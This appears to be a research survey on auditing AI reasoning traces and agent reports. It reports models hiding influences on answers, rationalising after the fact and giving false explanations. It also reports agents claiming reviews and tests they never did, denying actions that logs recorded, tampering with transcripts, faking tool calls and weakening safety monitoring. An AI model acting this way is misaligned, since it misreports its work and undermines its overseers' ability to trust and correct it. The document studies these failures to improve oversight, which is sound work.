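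A test set of rubrics can contain shortcuts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found that the text of a criterion, without the response being judged, can help predict a judge's verdict. If most criteria with a certain wording are met, a judge could score well by learning the wording. An auditor who builds a test set should therefore include, for each criterion, both responses that meet it and responses that don't.

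*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) separates two errors a model can make when reporting which factors influenced its answer. An omission leaves out a factor that did, and a false attribution names one that did not. The paper's score gives 0.50 to a model that names everything, names nothing or guesses. Plain accuracy would give 90% to a model that names nothing if only one factor in ten affected its answer.

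The most relevant evidence would come from graders with a known process. An auditor could use Plunkett and colleagues' approach to train one copy of a model on grades that a program computes from the four rubric items, and a second copy on grades that also include a hidden bonus for length. After confirming from each copy's grades that it had learned the intended rule, the auditor would run the planned audit on both to measure how often it detects the bonus and how often it wrongly flags the copy trained without one. Because the instructed traces were such a poor guide to the expert-labelled ones, the auditor should also plant several different shortcuts and treat the detection rate as an estimate for those shortcuts only.

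## How traces that pass inspection have misled auditors

A trace can pass every check of form and agreement and still mislead its reader. Researchers usually discover this by comparing the trace with evidence the reader did not have, such as the model's answer to a slightly different prompt or a log of its actions.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

The first well-known cases came from multiple-choice tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the position. When the pattern led them to a wrong option, they wrote detailed arguments for it, and a reader would have assumed that those arguments had produced the answer.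 Turpin and colleagues detected the pattern's influence by comparing these answers with answers to the same questions without the pattern.

Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models prompts that included a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4, and the model made up arithmetic that arrived at 4.

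Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, repeated this kind of test on twelve newer open models and examined their private reasoning and visible answers separately. In 11.8% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. An auditor who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the hints that had an effect. The share of cases in which only the private reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both places 58.8% of the time, but they acknowledged hints that Young classes as unethical only in their private reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

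In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and 0.0% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty found that the model often answers with just a letter, which leaves no room for an acknowledgement and may explain some of the gap. But a customer who sees only the answer is still misled.

Perturbing the input would have caught all these cases, because the answer changes when the hint is removed. The researchers knew what to remove, but an auditor has to guess. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the guessing. A language model proposes factors that might influence a decision and rewrites the inputs to vary each one. The system then checks whether the tested model's reasoning cites the factors that changed its decisions. For the essay grader, the language model might propose the student's name or the essay's length.

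An auditor can also misidentify the task that the reasoning addresses. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes traces in which Claude Sonnet replaced the task in its instructions with a safety evaluation. The reasoning looked responsible, and only an auditor who had the original instructions could have noticed the change. DeepSeek-V3 did the same in 5.3% of cases with a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and 14.6% without one. Auditors therefore need the exact instructions stored with each record.

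### Unfaithful or incomplete

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that omits a hint may only be incomplete. A model's computation uses many components at once, so any readable account must leave some of it out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. In every combination, when the answer changed, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on the same traces.

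Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. Unlearning a sentence changed the answer for at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces to which that test applied. So the reasoning often affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint. But neither test shows whether the trace gives the real reason for the answer.

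They also asked each question 128 times, to see whether the model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Their measure, *faithful@k*, is the probability that at least one of k traces mentions it:

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k),

where n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer and c is the number of those that mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B scored close to 0.9 with 16 traces, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, or consisted of black squares beside an option, extra traces made almost no difference.

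A model can score about 0.9 even if it mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces, because the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. An auditor normally has one trace per decision, and that trace would omit the hint 87% of the time.

Their strongest evidence is a causal mediation analysis showing that an unmentioned hint can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Suppose a teacher's note praises a student, and this leads the grader to describe the essay's evidence more generously and so give a higher grade. The sentence about evidence did affect the grade, but a reader would not know that the note had made it more generous.

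That grader departed from its rubric whether its trace is unfaithful or incomplete, because the note was not supposed to affect the grade. But the distinction affects how much of the rest of the record an auditor should believe. The four marks may still have affected the grade even though the trace left out the note.

### Reasons that fit the answer

A model can also reach a conclusion for one reason and justify it with a plausible argument from other facts. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested for this without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", so the correct answer to one was yes and to the other no. Each of 15 leading models answered every question ten times.

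In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. It gave that wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. Each argument supports its own answer, so an auditor who checked only whether the argument and answer agree would pass both.

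Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget had two such pairs (0.04%). A longer budget slightly raised Sonnet's rate. With the short budget, it sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but with the longer one it invented reasons to answer yes or no.

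The researchers acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then determine the answer. Two findings favour the view that the model fits its reasons to the answer. Models sometimes gave different release dates for the same film, which let them repeat their answer. Probes also detected part of the model's lean toward yes or no before the reasoning began. Neither finding is conclusive, but under either explanation the auditor has a problem, because the argument depends on the order of the question and the trace doesn't mention that.

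If a grader compares essays, an auditor can ask it whether essay A is stronger than B and then whether B is stronger than A. Comparing the two answers catches the fault, which reading either trace alone usually misses. The auditor should also compare the facts cited in the two traces, because a made-up fact can make an argument valid, as did the premises that models invented under steering.

### A different reason when someone asks

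An auditor who distrusts a record may ask the model to explain it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations mention a known influence. They gave three open models 50 requests, such as to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, each list included an expected item (Einstein, for the scientists) more than 99% of the time.

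The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's private reasoning with an instruction to leave out Einstein and one of two reasons. The extreme reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. After the model gave its list, the researchers asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They counted an explanation as disclosure only if it included the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

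| Model | Still listed the item, extreme reason | Still listed the item, plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly affected the lists, but the models usually gave other explanations for the omission, such as a focus on a diversity of fields. Zhang and colleagues showed that some audit rules reward a model for under-reporting an influence, but there was no such reward in this experiment.

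DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rates are probably too low, because they seem to cover all 100 responses to each request, including those that still listed the item and so had no omission to explain. If none of those responses counted as disclosure, the rate among changed lists would be roughly 63% for plausible reasons and 7% for extreme ones. The inserted sentence also combined an order with a reason. The order alone may have been enough to cause the omission, in which case the inserted reason was not the true cause either. Even so, an explanation about diversity of fields leaves out both.

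Hao and colleagues also found strong activations associated with deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) while the models wrote these explanations. This evidence is only suggestive, because those activations may not have driven the output.

Comparing the explanation with the private reasoning would have exposed the mismatch immediately. Customers of a closed model usually can't see that reasoning, so they should treat a follow-up explanation as new text that needs its own test. Anyone repeating the experiment also has to keep the earlier reasoning in the conversation, because a model without access to it can only guess what it was.

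### Work that the agent did not do

Agents also write reports of their actions, and these can describe work that never happened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems. Each agent had to review a set of files and report how it had scoped the review. All the files fit in each model's context window. The researchers used recorded tool calls to determine what text reached the model, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it did.

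In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, and disclosed it in only 19.6%. Even if the agent had claimed a complete review in every run where it opened all the files, only 366 of 775 such claims (47%) would have been true.

The false claims hid failures. Agents that made them missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted they had not opened every file missed even more, 76.8%, but they warned the reader in their reports. The researchers used large sets of files after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates may not apply to easier jobs.

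Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports from real software projects. Of 435 reports, 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. To see what kinds of claim agents get wrong, they also analysed 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. Most overstated the success of real work (69.3%), while only 3.8% misstated what action the agent had taken or when. Users may notice broken software more readily than a check that never ran, so the second figure could be too low. Three cases show how different the mistakes can be:

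- An agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. The directory contained ten. A user questioned the number, and a count of the files would have caught it.
- An agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean." Later validation found a formatting error. The full output and final status of the first check would have been better evidence.
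- An agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy." The health result was for an older version, and comparing version identifiers would have revealed this.

Outright invention seems less common in some settings. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) confirmed 13 cases in which coding agents overclaimed, but in all 288 steps where its software could read the tool calls, the agent had run the tests before writing its final message.

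Agents can also deny an action that happened. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents worked in folders containing a planted file with the same name as a legitimate software module, so a program could load the wrong one. The planted code ran in 62 trials, but agents mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

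### Why execution logs settle what a trace cannot

A model can generate the sentence "all tests passed" whether or not it has run any tests. But the software that runs a command creates the execution log entry when it does so, so if a complete log has no entry for a test, the test did not run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) applies this idea by counting a trace as containing fabricated tool use if the final answer reports an action or result from a tool but the step logs show no output from any tool.

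*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, reports and logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. Reports referred to only about one action in eleven, which is not necessarily a fault, since a short summary has to leave most actions out. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. A reader who compared the report with the plan would therefore think the agent had followed the plan more closely than it had.

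The log has to come from software that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried to tamper with the transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Even without tampering, the software that runs an agent can keep an inaccurate record. *Hearsay* (2026) found that such records would mislead a reader in 33 of 395 cases. Nearly all 33 came from one program, SWE-agent, which often left out some of an agent's parallel tool calls. A separate record of the traffic between the agent's software and the model can expose such gaps.

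Someone still has to decide whether the log supports the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small Claude model for claims that simple matching rules could not settle, then checked a sample by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the hand check found unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Yang and colleagues did better by giving GPT-6 Astra detailed instructions based on the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. It caught only 59.7% when given a one-sentence request instead.

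Logs are much less useful for checking a judgement. If the essay grader writes that it reread the second paragraph before marking the evidence item, a log can't confirm it, because rereading text already in the prompt requires no tool call. A log could show that the grader never opened an attached file, but not whether it used its four marks.

### What human reviewers notice

Researchers have tested how people read several kinds of trace, but apparently not a filled-in rubric or another record with named fields. The closest experiment is in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). Fifty participants read GPT-5's solutions, some with one planted error, in six formats. Three of the formats imposed an explicit structure: a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, or a general template applied to the case.

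| Format | Preferred overall | Correct traces wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.0% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary steps | 22.0% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0.0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then execution | 26.0% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Subproblems | 22.0% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template | 14.0% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants liked the plan format best, but located errors in it much less often than in ordinary steps. They did almost as well with subproblems as with ordinary steps. At most 50 people judged each format, and some of them saw the version with an error, so the differences in false alarms probably come from only a few people. The formats also didn't all contain the same errors. For factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats.

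Missing steps are particularly hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement with reasoning about an image and a short text. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of traces with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of traces that had none, so some of their correct reports on flawed traces were probably guesses. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, and people who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the model and find fewer faults.

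A checklist of what the result must satisfy may help reviewers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. Of three summary designs, people found the most errors with the one that listed the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. An interface based on these results helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed one. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In one case, a participant believed the displayed log, according to which the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

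*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked people to judge answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and maths problems. The table shows how often people accepted the answers when shown different kinds of explanation.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
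| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Its own figures don't support this for wrong answers, which people accepted about as often with a trace as without one. Acceptance of wrong answers was about four points higher with the argument for the answer, but with 25 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

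The participants' ratings are more informative for an auditor. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But DeepSeek-R1 had produced the answers, and a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. People therefore gave the highest rating to an account that could not have produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this confusion between plausible and faithful explanations.

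Other experiments give stronger evidence that explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people were less accurate when a wrong answer came with an explanation. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that citations raised people's self-reported trust. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that people's trust in answers based on retrieved documents did not always match the quality of those answers.

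Reviewers can miss defects even when they have access to the work itself. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident, because they had run generic checks that could not reveal the problem or had misread evidence that did.

Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The readers saw only a suggested category, without any reasoning.
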